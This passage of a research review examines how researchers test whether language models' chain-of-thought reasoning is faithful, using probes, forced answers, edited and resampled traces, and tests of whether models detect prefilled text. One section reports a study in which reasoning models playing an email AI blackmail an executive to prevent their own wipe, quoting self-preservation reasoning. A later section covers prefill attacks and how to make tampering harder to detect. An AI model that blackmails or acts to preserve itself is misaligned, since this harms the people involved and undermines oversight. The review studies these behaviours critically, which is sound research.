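These puzzles are a poor test of early answers, though, because models can't solve them without reasoning. Llama's accuracy was 17.8% when it answered directly, about the same as guessing, and 51.1% when it wrote out its reasoning. The probe may have found no final answer because the model hadn't worked one out yet. The result shows what else a probe can pick up, but not that the early readings in *Reasoning Theater* came from the same source.

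Han and colleagues' own counterexample suggests that the probes were not just detecting the option the model would mention next. The team tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with thinking turned on, using an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, and looked at every point in the reasoning where the next option the model would mention differed from its final answer. At the earlier of the two layers tested, the probe for the final answer was 62.8 points more accurate than always choosing the most common letter, while the probe for the next option was only 23.0 points more accurate. At the later layer, the corresponding gains were 57.6 and 17.3 points.

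The final-answer probe was 40.2 points better than that baseline before any option appeared in the trace. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. This is strong evidence that the probe was detecting something specific to the model, since a probe that solved the questions independently should have favoured the correct answer.

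The control in *Reasoning Theater* is weaker on this point. The researchers trained a probe on random labels and found that it did little better than chance on new questions. They concluded that their real probe was reading out information rather than doing its own computation. But random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new questions, so a probe trained on them would have failed however much computation it could do.

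Han and colleagues can't say why the final answer dominated in one setting and the next mention in the other, because the two settings differed in model, task, positions and probe. They tried to run the missing combinations, but the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on the puzzles. The difference in model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in an exploratory run on MMLU with Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer was also ahead, by 35.6 points at one layer, although the next mention had been far ahead in the same model on the puzzles.

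The sizes of these leads also call for caution. The final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next option mentioned keeps changing, so the final answer is easier for a probe to learn. Researchers who report an early answer should still train a second probe on the next option mentioned, to show how much of the result comes from words the model is about to write.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

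Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, also altered what their probe had found. They gave five small instruction-tuned models yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They averaged the activations at the last token before the reasoning began, separately for questions the model would answer "yes" and questions it would answer "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the network's activations that separates the two answers.

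They scored this probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations along this direction while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than an equally strong push in a random direction. In one case, the model justified its new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The direction the probe found before the reasoning can therefore affect both the reasoning and the answer. This is better evidence that the model uses that direction than the probe's predictions alone.

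The researchers kept steering the model until it had written its answer, so part of the effect could come from directly favouring one final word. They also doubt that the direction represents the answer itself. It may represent a general idea such as "implausible", which implies "no" when the question is whether a sentence is plausible. The same kind of steering had little success on the one reasoning model they tried, so the result may not apply to the models that most truncation studies use.

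Even when a probe can easily read a model's early answer, that answer may still change. On an anachronism-spotting task, the probe's AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with a misleading version, more than half of its previously correct answers changed. Their term "pre-committed" seems too strong for an answer that a few sentences can change.

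Information can also affect one part of a model's behaviour and have little effect on another. In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the activations from just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate with those from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate 70.0% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing.

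### Estimates of when a model commits

Other researchers have tried to find when a model settles on an answer, and their estimates range from before the first word of reasoning to just before the last step. Much of this variation comes from which tasks they use and how they measure commitment.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found that models commit to an answer late on tasks they have to solve in steps. One task asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. For a model trained on such tasks, they recorded the probability that a probe assigned to the final answer after each digit was counted. With one digit left, the probability was 0.51, about chance. After the last digit, it was 0.97. The whole list was in the prompt from the start, so at 0.51 the model had the information it needed but had not yet finished counting.

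On questions that mainly test knowledge, Xu and colleagues' probe could predict the answer early. On almost every task, its early predictions were less accurate than the answers the same model gave when it had to respond without reasoning. The probe may have missed part of what the model knew, or the model may have computed more of the answer when it had to give one. In the second case, a direct answer partly reflects computation caused by the demand for an answer. Xu and colleagues call the early signal a "gist" and doubt that it comes from a precise plan.

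In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to find when a model commits to an answer. They cut traces after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the questions. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family affects the boundary's position more than difficulty does, contrary to *Reasoning Theater*.

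That conclusion applies only to some questions. They dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 50 points. This removed many of the easy questions on which *Reasoning Theater* found the most performative reasoning, so the two results don't really conflict.

Scalena and colleagues then trained probes to predict where the boundary would fall. For GPT-OSS-20B on competition maths, the probe detected it on time or within two sentences in 92% of traces. They take this as evidence that the boundary is a stable internal property of the model. But they trained the probe on labels from forced answers, so its predictions would tend to match those labels even if forcing distorted what the model believed. They acknowledge this limitation and describe their forcing text as "itself a soft intervention".

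Their probe does show that the activations before a demand help to predict how the model will respond to it, even on kinds of question the probe was not trained on. Forced answers therefore depend on the model's state at the cut, not only on the inserted text. But the answer may not have existed before the demand. The activations in the coat trace could show that the model now has both the $60 and the 10%, which would be enough to predict that it will answer $66 if asked, even if it hasn't yet done the calculation.

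Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens, which needs no trained probe. It takes activations from partway through the network and passes them straight to the network's output stage, which gives a probability for each possible next token. At each step of a trace, they recorded whether the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, and whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven sets of questions, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

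The researchers classified 58.0% of the mismatches as "confabulated steps", in which the model seems to have settled on an answer but keeps writing plausible reasoning. Cutting a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step. This supports the idea that the model no longer needs much of the text that follows, although some of the random cuts would have come before it had an answer.

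A step counts as confabulated if the two measures disagree and the probability has barely changed since the previous step. This definition is looser than the name suggests, since a trace that names the correct answer while its probability stays low would also qualify. Li and colleagues estimate that 85.4% of these steps came from traces where the probability had not settled at least two steps before the text stated the answer. In a subset of 1,704 steps they checked, the average probability was 0.851, so many of them do seem to follow a settled answer. The overall figure of 58.0% is harder to interpret.

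The logit lens can also miss an answer that the model has already worked out. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B derived that the minimum of an expression had to be at least 16. The probability of the correct answer was 0.00 at that step and rose to 1.00 at the next, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." Li and colleagues accept that their method may detect readiness to write the answer rather than knowledge of the solution, which is much the same problem that Han and colleagues found with probes. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect a model settling on a wrong one.

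To test whether the signal mattered, Li and colleagues removed the direction for the answer token from the activations. In one model, this changed whether the answer was correct in 55% of 20 cases. This was the largest effect they found, and they reported results for whichever intervention strength had changed the answer's probability most. At high strengths, the model sometimes wrote only repeated fragments of the answer word, so some answers may have changed because the intervention damaged the model's ability to respond.

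### What agreement can show

When a probe and a forced answer agree early in a trace, we can usually conclude that the model's activations contained information pointing to the answer before the model was forced to give one, and that the model could turn this information into an answer without writing more reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, this agreement makes it unlikely that the forcing text produced most of the answers on its own.

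But two accurate methods will inevitably agree to some extent. If each matches the final answer 90% of the time, they must match each other at least 80% of the time, even if they measure different things. Questions the model gets wrong are therefore more useful. If both methods gave the model's own wrong answer before it appeared in the trace, general knowledge of the subject would not explain the match. Han and colleagues did only half of this test on the 102 wrong answers. They used a probe but did not force answers from the same points.

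When a probe and a forced answer disagree, the disagreement doesn't tell us which to trust. The probe may have failed only because the researchers chose the wrong design. The two probes in *Reasoning Theater* used activations from the same model and layer, but one was right 31.85% of the time and the other 87.98%. In Han and colleagues' puzzles, some probes failed even to learn which candidate the model was about to name, although another design had identified it with 96.6% accuracy in a similar setting. A probe's failure to find an answer is therefore weak evidence that the forced answer was new.

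A model may still change its answer after that answer has been read correctly. In another example from *Reasoning Theater*, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe's top prediction was option B, which would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% after the model had considered each option. At step 38, the model's reasoning identified the difference between the two versions, and both it and the probe switched to C. Someone who stopped the trace at step 37 might have dismissed the remaining steps as performance, even though they included the correction.

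## Edited reasoning compared with resampled reasoning

Truncation keeps the model's words up to the cut, whereas an edit replaces some of them. In the coat trace, an experimenter might change the second sentence to "A quarter of 80 is 30, so the sale price is $50" and let the model continue. A model that relied on the written price would then arrive at $55, which isn't one of the options.

Suppose the model answers $66 anyway. It may have worked out the answer internally and never needed the written price. Or it may normally rely on the written price but have recalculated this time because the sum was obviously wrong. In that case, the edit removed the dependence the experimenter wanted to measure.

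The distribution-shift objection is that the model would not have written the edited text itself, so it may be reacting to the text's oddity rather than its content.

### Deleted pixels and deleted words

The objection is older than reasoning models. Researchers often test which parts of a picture an image classifier relies on by blanking out some of the pixels and measuring how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that a mostly blank picture is unlike anything in the training data. Accuracy could therefore fall because the picture is strange, even if the missing pixels didn't matter.

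They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the pictures, and most of the drop came from the first classifier's unfamiliarity with damaged pictures.

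Hooker and colleagues accept that retraining also has a drawback, since the retrained classifier is not the one they set out to explain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that rankings based only on this test can mislead, partly because the scores depend on the structure of the data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought the objection needed a better argument. They wrote that, for a single trained model, the prediction clearly changed because the experimenter replaced some of the input. But people expect the result to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model's response to input unlike that data depends heavily on chance, such as the random numbers it started training with.

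They give the example of a classifier that learns to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, the experimenter replaces the word with a blank token that never appeared in training. The classifier can't have learned its response to the blank from the data, but every importance score depends on that response.

Hase and colleagues addressed this problem by including partly blanked texts in training. Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average but rose by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. Scores on a common measure of explanation quality also fell by as much as 24 points, which suggests that unfamiliar input had inflated the original scores.

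Both solutions change the model, so they don't help us learn what an existing model believed. But Hase and colleagues' version of the objection applies well to reasoning traces. If an edit changes a model's answer, the edit certainly caused the change, but it is unclear whether the model depends on its own unedited words in the same way.

A wrong sum differs from a blank picture because language models learn from text full of mistakes and corrections, and reasoning models often check their own work. Their response to a wrong sum is therefore likely to be learned behaviour, such as recalculating, rather than an accident of training. This makes the response more sensible but no easier to interpret, since the model might not have recalculated without the edit.

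### Adding mistakes and paraphrasing

Lanham and colleagues used edits as a second test for post-hoc reasoning. They replaced one sentence of a trace with a mistaken version, let the model write the rest and checked whether its final answer changed. The eight question sets ranked in nearly the same order as they had with early answering, but on every set, a mistake changed the answer more often than cutting the trace short did. The area above the curve was 0.52 for mistakes and 0.44 for cuts on AQuA, and 0.07 and 0.02 on ARC Easy.

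Inserting a mistake can change a model's answer more than cutting its reasoning short, because a cut only removes information, while a mistake adds false information that can lead the model to a different answer. Lanham and colleagues also sampled a fresh continuation after each mistake. Fresh continuations sometimes reach a different answer even without a mistake, so randomness probably explains part of the difference.

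In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. After an edit changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and then chose 4.67%. The model clearly used the edited figure, but it is implausible that it believed the answer was 4.67% before the edit. A changed answer is therefore much better evidence about how a model uses text than about what it believed.

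Lanham and colleagues also tested whether a trace carries hidden information in its exact wording. A language model that could not see the question paraphrased the start of each trace, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all question sets, so the exact wording probably didn't matter much.

Newer reasoning models can recover from edits to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine open-weight models at five points, using only problems that all nine could solve. Their seven edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. They sampled eight continuations after each edit, and in most settings a majority of the eight were correct for nearly every problem.

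The models often recovered by expressing doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes made the trace more than 200% longer. An answer that comes after so much new reasoning is weak evidence of the model's state when the trace was edited. Recovery also doesn't show that the model had been ignoring its trace, since the question was still there and the model could solve it again.

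Paraphrasing, which von Recum and colleagues had classed as benign, shortened the traces, lowered accuracy and made expressions of doubt less common. A model without reasoning training wrote the paraphrases, which read more like textbook solutions. In one, "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" became "To solve this problem, I need to". Models tend to continue in the style of the text before them, so a polished opening probably led to less checking. An experimenter who assumed that only the meaning mattered would have misread the fall in accuracy as evidence about the model's reasoning.

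### Inserting doubts into a blackmail plan

One way to avoid odd text is to use sentences that the model writes itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with handwritten edits, mainly in a fictional scenario about blackmail. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is having an affair and plans to wipe it at 5 pm. Models sometimes threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe.

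For each of four open-weight reasoning models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. To discourage blackmail, they then inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, mentioned consequences, suggested a pause, questioned the approach or proposed an alternative. They ran the same test in a whistleblowing scenario, which also involves exposing private information.

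The inserted sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's traces, taken from the same model's traces in a different context, or resampled. To resample, the researchers had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those closest to the intended meaning. Only the resampled sentences count as on-policy, because the model wrote them at the point of insertion.

The researchers classified the text immediately around each insertion by whether the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan. They repeat the test on MATH, a set of competition maths questions, in an appendix.

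| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
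| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

The difference in final decisions was much larger. All three kinds of off-policy insertion mostly left the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing nearly unchanged. Resampled insertions had larger effects, and in some cases cut the rate to zero. Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can "understate or distort causal influence", and that resampling is a more reliable way to intervene.

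### Whether a larger effect is more accurate

The results show that handwritten edits can lead researchers to underestimate how much a change in reasoning could matter. Someone who tried only the handwritten doubts might have concluded that doubt has no effect on blackmail. But a larger measured effect isn't necessarily more accurate. Inserting "I have decided not to threaten anyone" would probably have a very large effect, but it would reveal little about the role of doubt.

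A model's activations depend only on the text, so a handwritten sentence and a resampled one have identical effects if their wording is the same. Any difference in their effects must therefore come from the wording. The resampled sentence is more likely in that context, but it may also say something different from the handwritten one.

The examples in *Thought Branches* suggest that resampled sentences often differ in meaning from handwritten ones in the same category. In one trace, the model had been considering whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", which rejects that particular idea. A handwritten sentence from the same category, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could refer to almost anything. Another example, apparently also resampled, expresses a "pause" with "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess." That is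 a new plan and not just a pause, so it would not be surprising if it changed the outcome more than "Wait, let me think about this more carefully."

The blackmail figures in the table fit this explanation. Handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones (64.7% compared with 67.4%), so the model was not simply ignoring them. The model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan in 10.7% of handwritten cases and 21.1% of resampled cases, which is a bigger local difference. If one kind of sentence changed many more decisions but a similar number of plans, the plan changes probably led in different directions, and the content of the sentences could explain that.

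Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write insertions, giving it access to the probability the model assigned to each token. These insertions still had less effect than resampled sentences. The researchers take this as evidence that matching the model's own distribution matters more than the raw probability of the words. It could equally mean that improbable wording was not the main reason the handwritten sentences had so little effect.

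The choice of positions may also have biased the main comparison. The researchers inserted sentences at the five positions in each trace where resampling had already changed the outcome most, which would tend to favour resampled insertions. But they found a similar pattern at random positions, so this choice can't fully explain the result.

The maths results are the main reason not to generalise. Resampled sentences had no local effect 32.3% of the time, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones, which reverses the pattern in the blackmail scenario. Handwritten sentences also changed the plan more often. However, on a separate scale from 0 to 5, resampled sentences had a slightly larger average local effect (3.84 compared with 3.49). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. A sampled "let me check that" may also be so routine in a maths trace that it changes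 little.

A fairer comparison would keep the content the same and vary only how likely the model is to use the wording. Researchers could take a resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" and rewrite it in words the model would rarely use, without making it vaguer. If the effect disappeared, the unusual wording would be the likely cause.

Resampling also measures something slightly different from belief. It shows how the model's natural distribution of answers differs after different sentences it could have written, but not which kind of sentence it was more likely to write. Measuring that would require counting how often each kind appears in unselected samples, whereas this experiment selected sentences with the desired meaning.

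### Why a deleted thought can return

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning leaves in place the text that led the model to write it. If an experimenter removes "The 10% applies to $60" from the coat trace, the model still has the question and the sale price, and will probably write something similar in the next sentence or two. The final answer won't change, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the deleted thought was unimportant.

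Macar and colleagues measured this tendency, which they call resilience. They resample from the sentence's position and find the sentence in the new text that is closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from the matching sentence's position. The resilience score is the number of rounds before the new text no longer contains a close enough match.

They then measured importance using only those continuations in which the idea never returned. Let P be the distribution of outcomes in those continuations, and Q the distribution with the original sentence in place. The importance of the sentence is

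D(P‖Q) = the sum over all outcomes a of P(a) × ln(P(a) ÷ Q(a))

This score is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If there were only two possible outcomes, and blackmail happened 90% of the time with the sentence and 60% without it, the score would be about 0.31.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after roughly one to four rounds of resampling. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points if there were two outcomes at roughly even odds. Sentences that set out a plan were more important. All the categories had looked about equally important before the researchers excluded continuations in which the idea returned.

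The self-preservation result is a reason not to take a stated motive at face value, but it concerns only the sentences that state a motive. A model could act to preserve itself without writing that it wants to, and Macar and colleagues say that their test of the text can't rule this out.

The result for plans is harder to interpret. A model that ends up blackmailing Kyle will nearly always have written a plan to do so in its trace. Keeping only the continuations with no such plan therefore removes most of the ones that end in blackmail, whatever caused the model to choose it. The original sentence may have led the model to blackmail, but the score would also be high if the model had already decided before writing that sentence.

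### Moving a trace to a question without its hint

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study traces that leave out a reason for the answer. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model questions from MMLU with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

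They then moved the trace, one sentence at a time, into a prompt with the same question but no hint. After each sentence, they let the model continue freely 100 times. This separates the effect of the written reasoning from the direct effect of the hint, because the new prompt contains the reasoning but not the hint.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was present, and the increase was usually gradual rather than a jump at one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. They think the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, and that the model does reason its way to the wrong answer.

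The absence of a jump is evidence against these traces containing one obvious lie. The rise is weaker evidence, because the researchers selected traces that ended in the hinted answer. The natural probability of an answer normally rises along traces that end in it, with or without a hint. A better comparison would use traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

A gradual rise also does not show that the model was undecided while it wrote. With the hint in its prompt, it might have favoured B from the first word and only slowly written out the case for B. The transplant measures how far the written text alone leads the model towards B. To find out what the model favoured as it wrote, the researchers would also have needed to measure its answers from the same points with the hint still in the prompt.

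### Shuffled and corrupted reasoning

More drastic edits can leave a surprising amount of a trace's usefulness intact. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, took complete rationales, rearranged their words and asked a model for an answer. These are the results for 1,500 trials on MMLU-Pro:

| Text available before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rationale | 49.9% |
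| All words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Shuffled blocks of three words | 78.3% |
| Shuffled sentences | 83.5% |
| Original rationale | 84.2% |

Shuffling the sentences made almost no difference, and even putting the words in random order was much better than giving no rationale. Shuffling three-word blocks instead of single words closed more than half the gap between shuffled words and shuffled sentences. The pattern was similar across eight combinations of models and three sets of questions, although some open-ended maths tasks needed slightly longer blocks. Wang and Wei conclude that most of the benefit of a finished rationale comes from its words and which words appear next to each other.

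They ruled out some simpler explanations. They found little or no effect when they removed sentences that stated the answer, and almost no benefit from Wikipedia passages on the same topic. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only about 6% to 8% of the time, so it was using more than the name of the answer.

In the coat trace, the three-word phrase "applies to $60" resolves the main difficulty in the question wherever it appears. If an experimenter corrupts a later sentence and the model still answers B, this phrase may have been enough to produce that answer. An answer that stays the same after an edit can therefore depend on clues elsewhere in the trace, and the model need not have had the answer before it wrote them.

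But Wang and Wei's results don't show that models ignore the order of an argument when it is intact. A person can often guess the point of a jumbled paragraph but would still read a normal one from start to finish. A model might likewise follow an intact argument and rely on the individual words only when the order is scrambled. The experiment also used finished rationales, so its results may not apply to earlier points in a trace, where the model hasn't yet written many of the useful words.

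Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made smaller edits and measured confidence as well as the answer. They corrupted one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". They then compared how far the correct answer led the best alternative in the model's raw scores for the next token:

confidence lost = (lead with original trace − lead with corrupted trace) ÷ size of the lead with original trace × 100%

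If the lead fell from 4 to 1, the loss would be 75%. A negative loss means the lead grew. To make their edits less odd, the researchers discarded corrupted steps if the model assigned them a much lower probability than the originals. This is a sensible precaution, but a step can be fairly likely as text and still be an obvious error.

On school maths problems, the average loss was about 96% for a Llama model and a DeepSeek model, and 61.5% for Gemma 2 9B. On a set of logic puzzles, the average loss was 20.6% for Llama, 84.3% for DeepSeek and −52.5% for Gemma, although Gemma solved 99% of the puzzles with the original trace. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had already computed the answers and that its written reasoning interfered.

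Gemma's accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 99% to 78% when the researchers corrupted the reasoning, which shouldn't happen if the reasoning was only a distraction. The average may be negative because the original lead was very small on a few puzzles. If a lead grows from 0.5 to 2, for example, the score is −300%, enough to cancel out several large losses.

The high scores are also hard to interpret, because the researchers deleted every step after the corrupted one. Confidence could fall because of the error or because the later steps were missing. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a low score could also mean that the earlier steps were already enough to reach the answer. Cutting the trace at the same point without corrupting anything would separate the effect of the error from that of the missing steps. Without that comparison, the measure can't show whether the model already believed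 the answer before the corrupted step or needed the deleted steps to reach it.

### How an edit can change the way a model uses its reasoning

The most direct evidence for the distribution-shift objection comes from *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study of GPT-OSS-20B adding pairs of three-digit numbers. The researchers produced 256 traces in a standard format, changed a digit in one step and checked whether the next number the model wrote changed to match.

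On average across five steps, it did so 39.3% of the time. At one step, the model only had to copy the sum it had just written, but it copied the altered sum only about half the time and otherwise gave the original. Kang and colleagues infer that when it gave the original, the model had already determined its answer independently of the trace. That inference seems too strong, because the two numbers that made up the sum were still in the trace and the model could have added them again.

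When the researchers let the model continue freely after an edit, it usually corrected the error openly, as it did in 44 of the 60 continuations they read. It carried the error through to its final answer in only 2. In 8, it gave the correct total despite the faulty working, and in the remaining 6 it added steps that compensated for the error. For instance, after an edit to 252 + 175, it rewrote the sum as 252 + 500 − 325 and still reached 427.

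Kang and colleagues then tested whether the edit had changed how the model used the altered number. At the second of the three additions, the model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time when its attention could adjust normally. When the researchers fixed its attention to the pattern from unedited problems, that rose to 73.3%.

Fixing attention could have disrupted the model in some other way. In a control that fixed attention to the pattern from other edited problems, the model followed the altered number only 14.7% of the time. This makes it likely that the model normally uses the written number much more than the plain edit suggested, and uses it less after an edit.

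The effect of altering the model's activations at different layers is consistent with this. When Kang and colleagues altered activations in the middle layers and left the text unchanged, the model mostly followed the altered value. When they altered the earliest or latest layers, it mostly gave the original answer. They suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then relies on other information, whereas a change in the middle layers comes too late for it to adjust.

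Some scores alter the numbers in a step and treat the step as unimportant if the answer doesn't change. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), for example, makes small random changes to the numbers in a trace, forces an early answer and classes steps with little effect as "decorative". This is a problem if the model stops using a number after it is altered, because an essential step could then look decorative. Forcing an answer might also have the opposite effect, because it leaves the model no room to write a correction.

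The 73.3% figure also isn't a pure measure of normal behaviour, because fixing attention prevents adjustments that the model might make on an ordinary problem. The task was easy addition, and most of the other steps showed a weaker pattern. But the two figures come from the same model and the same altered numbers, and they would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the written sum mattered. An answer that stays the same after a textual edit is therefore weak evidence that the model had reached it before the edit.

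## Tests of whether models notice inserted text

After Kang and colleagues altered a number in GPT-OSS-20B's working, the model relied on that number less than it normally would. This may be only because the number didn't fit the sum, or the model may also have treated the altered text as written by someone else.

If a model treats inserted text as someone else's, its answer may not show what the experimenter wanted to learn. Suppose an experimenter adds "A quarter of 80 is 30, so the sale price is $50" to the coat trace to see where the model's own reasoning would lead from there. If the model takes the sentence for another person's mistake, its answer shows how it responds to that person's reasoning. Misalignment-continuation tests have the same problem. The evaluator wants to know whether the model would continue its own misconduct, but a model that recognises the transcript as foreign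 shows only whether it would continue someone else's.

### Detection and resistance

Wang and colleagues call a model's ability to tell inserted or altered text from its own "prefill awareness" and measured two signs of it. Detection means the model correctly answers, when asked, that some of its earlier text is not its own. Resistance means it abandons the position in the inserted text and returns to its usual answer, whether or not it mentions anything odd.

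To measure resistance, the researchers needed questions that a model usually answers the same way. They collected 1,527 low-stakes choices, such as between a wildflower garden and a manicured lawn, and asked each in seven ways. They kept a question only if the model chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. They avoided politics and ethics because a model that resists harmful text may just be following its safety training. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test.

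Each model then wrote text in favour of the option it normally rejects. The researchers inserted this text as unfinished reasoning, as the opening of a reply or as a complete earlier reply. After the model had continued, they asked whether any of its earlier text came from a prefill attack, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately. These are the results for Opus 4.5:

| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
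|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the reply | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on altered and unaltered text. Opus scored 67.6% for tampered reasoning. It never flagged text that it had written without interference, so its success rate on unaltered text was 100%. It therefore caught about 35% of the tampering, since (35.2% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 67.6%.

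Opus resisted tampered reasoning 48.6% of the time. Across all models and kinds of tampering, the correlation between balanced accuracy at detecting inserted text and resistance to it was only 0.08, so models that were good at detecting it were not noticeably better at resisting it.

Within a single condition, detection and resistance can still go together. The table implies that Opus resisted in about two thirds of the cases where it flagged tampered reasoning, and in 38% of the cases where it didn't. But resistance may have led to detection, since the researchers asked their question after the model had finished replying. In one example, the inserted reasoning favoured saltwater and Opus answered "Freshwater". It later cited this contradiction, which it had created by resisting, as evidence of tampering. A model's later denial that it wrote the reasoning therefore doesn't show that it noticed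 anything while it was writing.

### Style, preference and other cues

Claude models detected inserted text mainly by its style. When another model rewrote the text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose 4.7-fold, which would raise a 33% detection rate to about 70%. Text that argued against the model's usual preference raised the odds only 1.7-fold. For Gemini 3 Flash, rewriting had no effect, but text that opposed its preference raised the odds 3.7-fold.

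Inserted text was much harder to detect when it imitated the model's own replies more closely. When Opus wrote the inserted text using five of its own ordinary replies as examples, its detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Some models that had seemed unable to detect inserted text could do so when the clue was more obvious. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of inserted text in capital letters, but 95.7% of text in a cutesy internet style full of stutters and "uwu".

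Opus mentioned an odd structure, usually the imitation thinking block, in 97% of its explanations for flagging tampered reasoning, so the result may not apply to real reasoning. But the block can't be the whole explanation, because an untampered reply that Wang and colleagues print also contains one, and Opus never flagged untampered replies in the main test.

Rewriting the text had little effect on resistance. The odds of resistance were 32 times higher when the text went against Opus's usual preference, but this is largely due to how resistance is measured. When the text supports the model's usual answer, the model can "resist" only by giving that answer up. A separate test provides better evidence that resistance comes from the model's preferences. Opus resisted much more often on questions it had originally answered more consistently, while detection stayed about the same.

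Opus resisted tampered reasoning even more often on 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking (86.8% of the time), but its balanced accuracy at detecting the tampering fell to 52.7%, close to chance. It usually blamed the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. In one case, the researchers inserted a reply claiming that it was wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus apparently accepted the reply as its own, then reversed it, saying that its first response "was overthinking it to an absurd degree". An experimenter who saw only the new answer might wrongly conclude that Opus had recognised the prefill.

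### How much the question matters

Detection rates also depend on how researchers ask. Opus detected less tampering when the question didn't mention prefill attacks. When it could reason before answering, it detected 95% of tampered reasoning with a balanced accuracy of 96%, so it must have raised few false alarms. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their standard figures as lower bounds on what Opus can detect.

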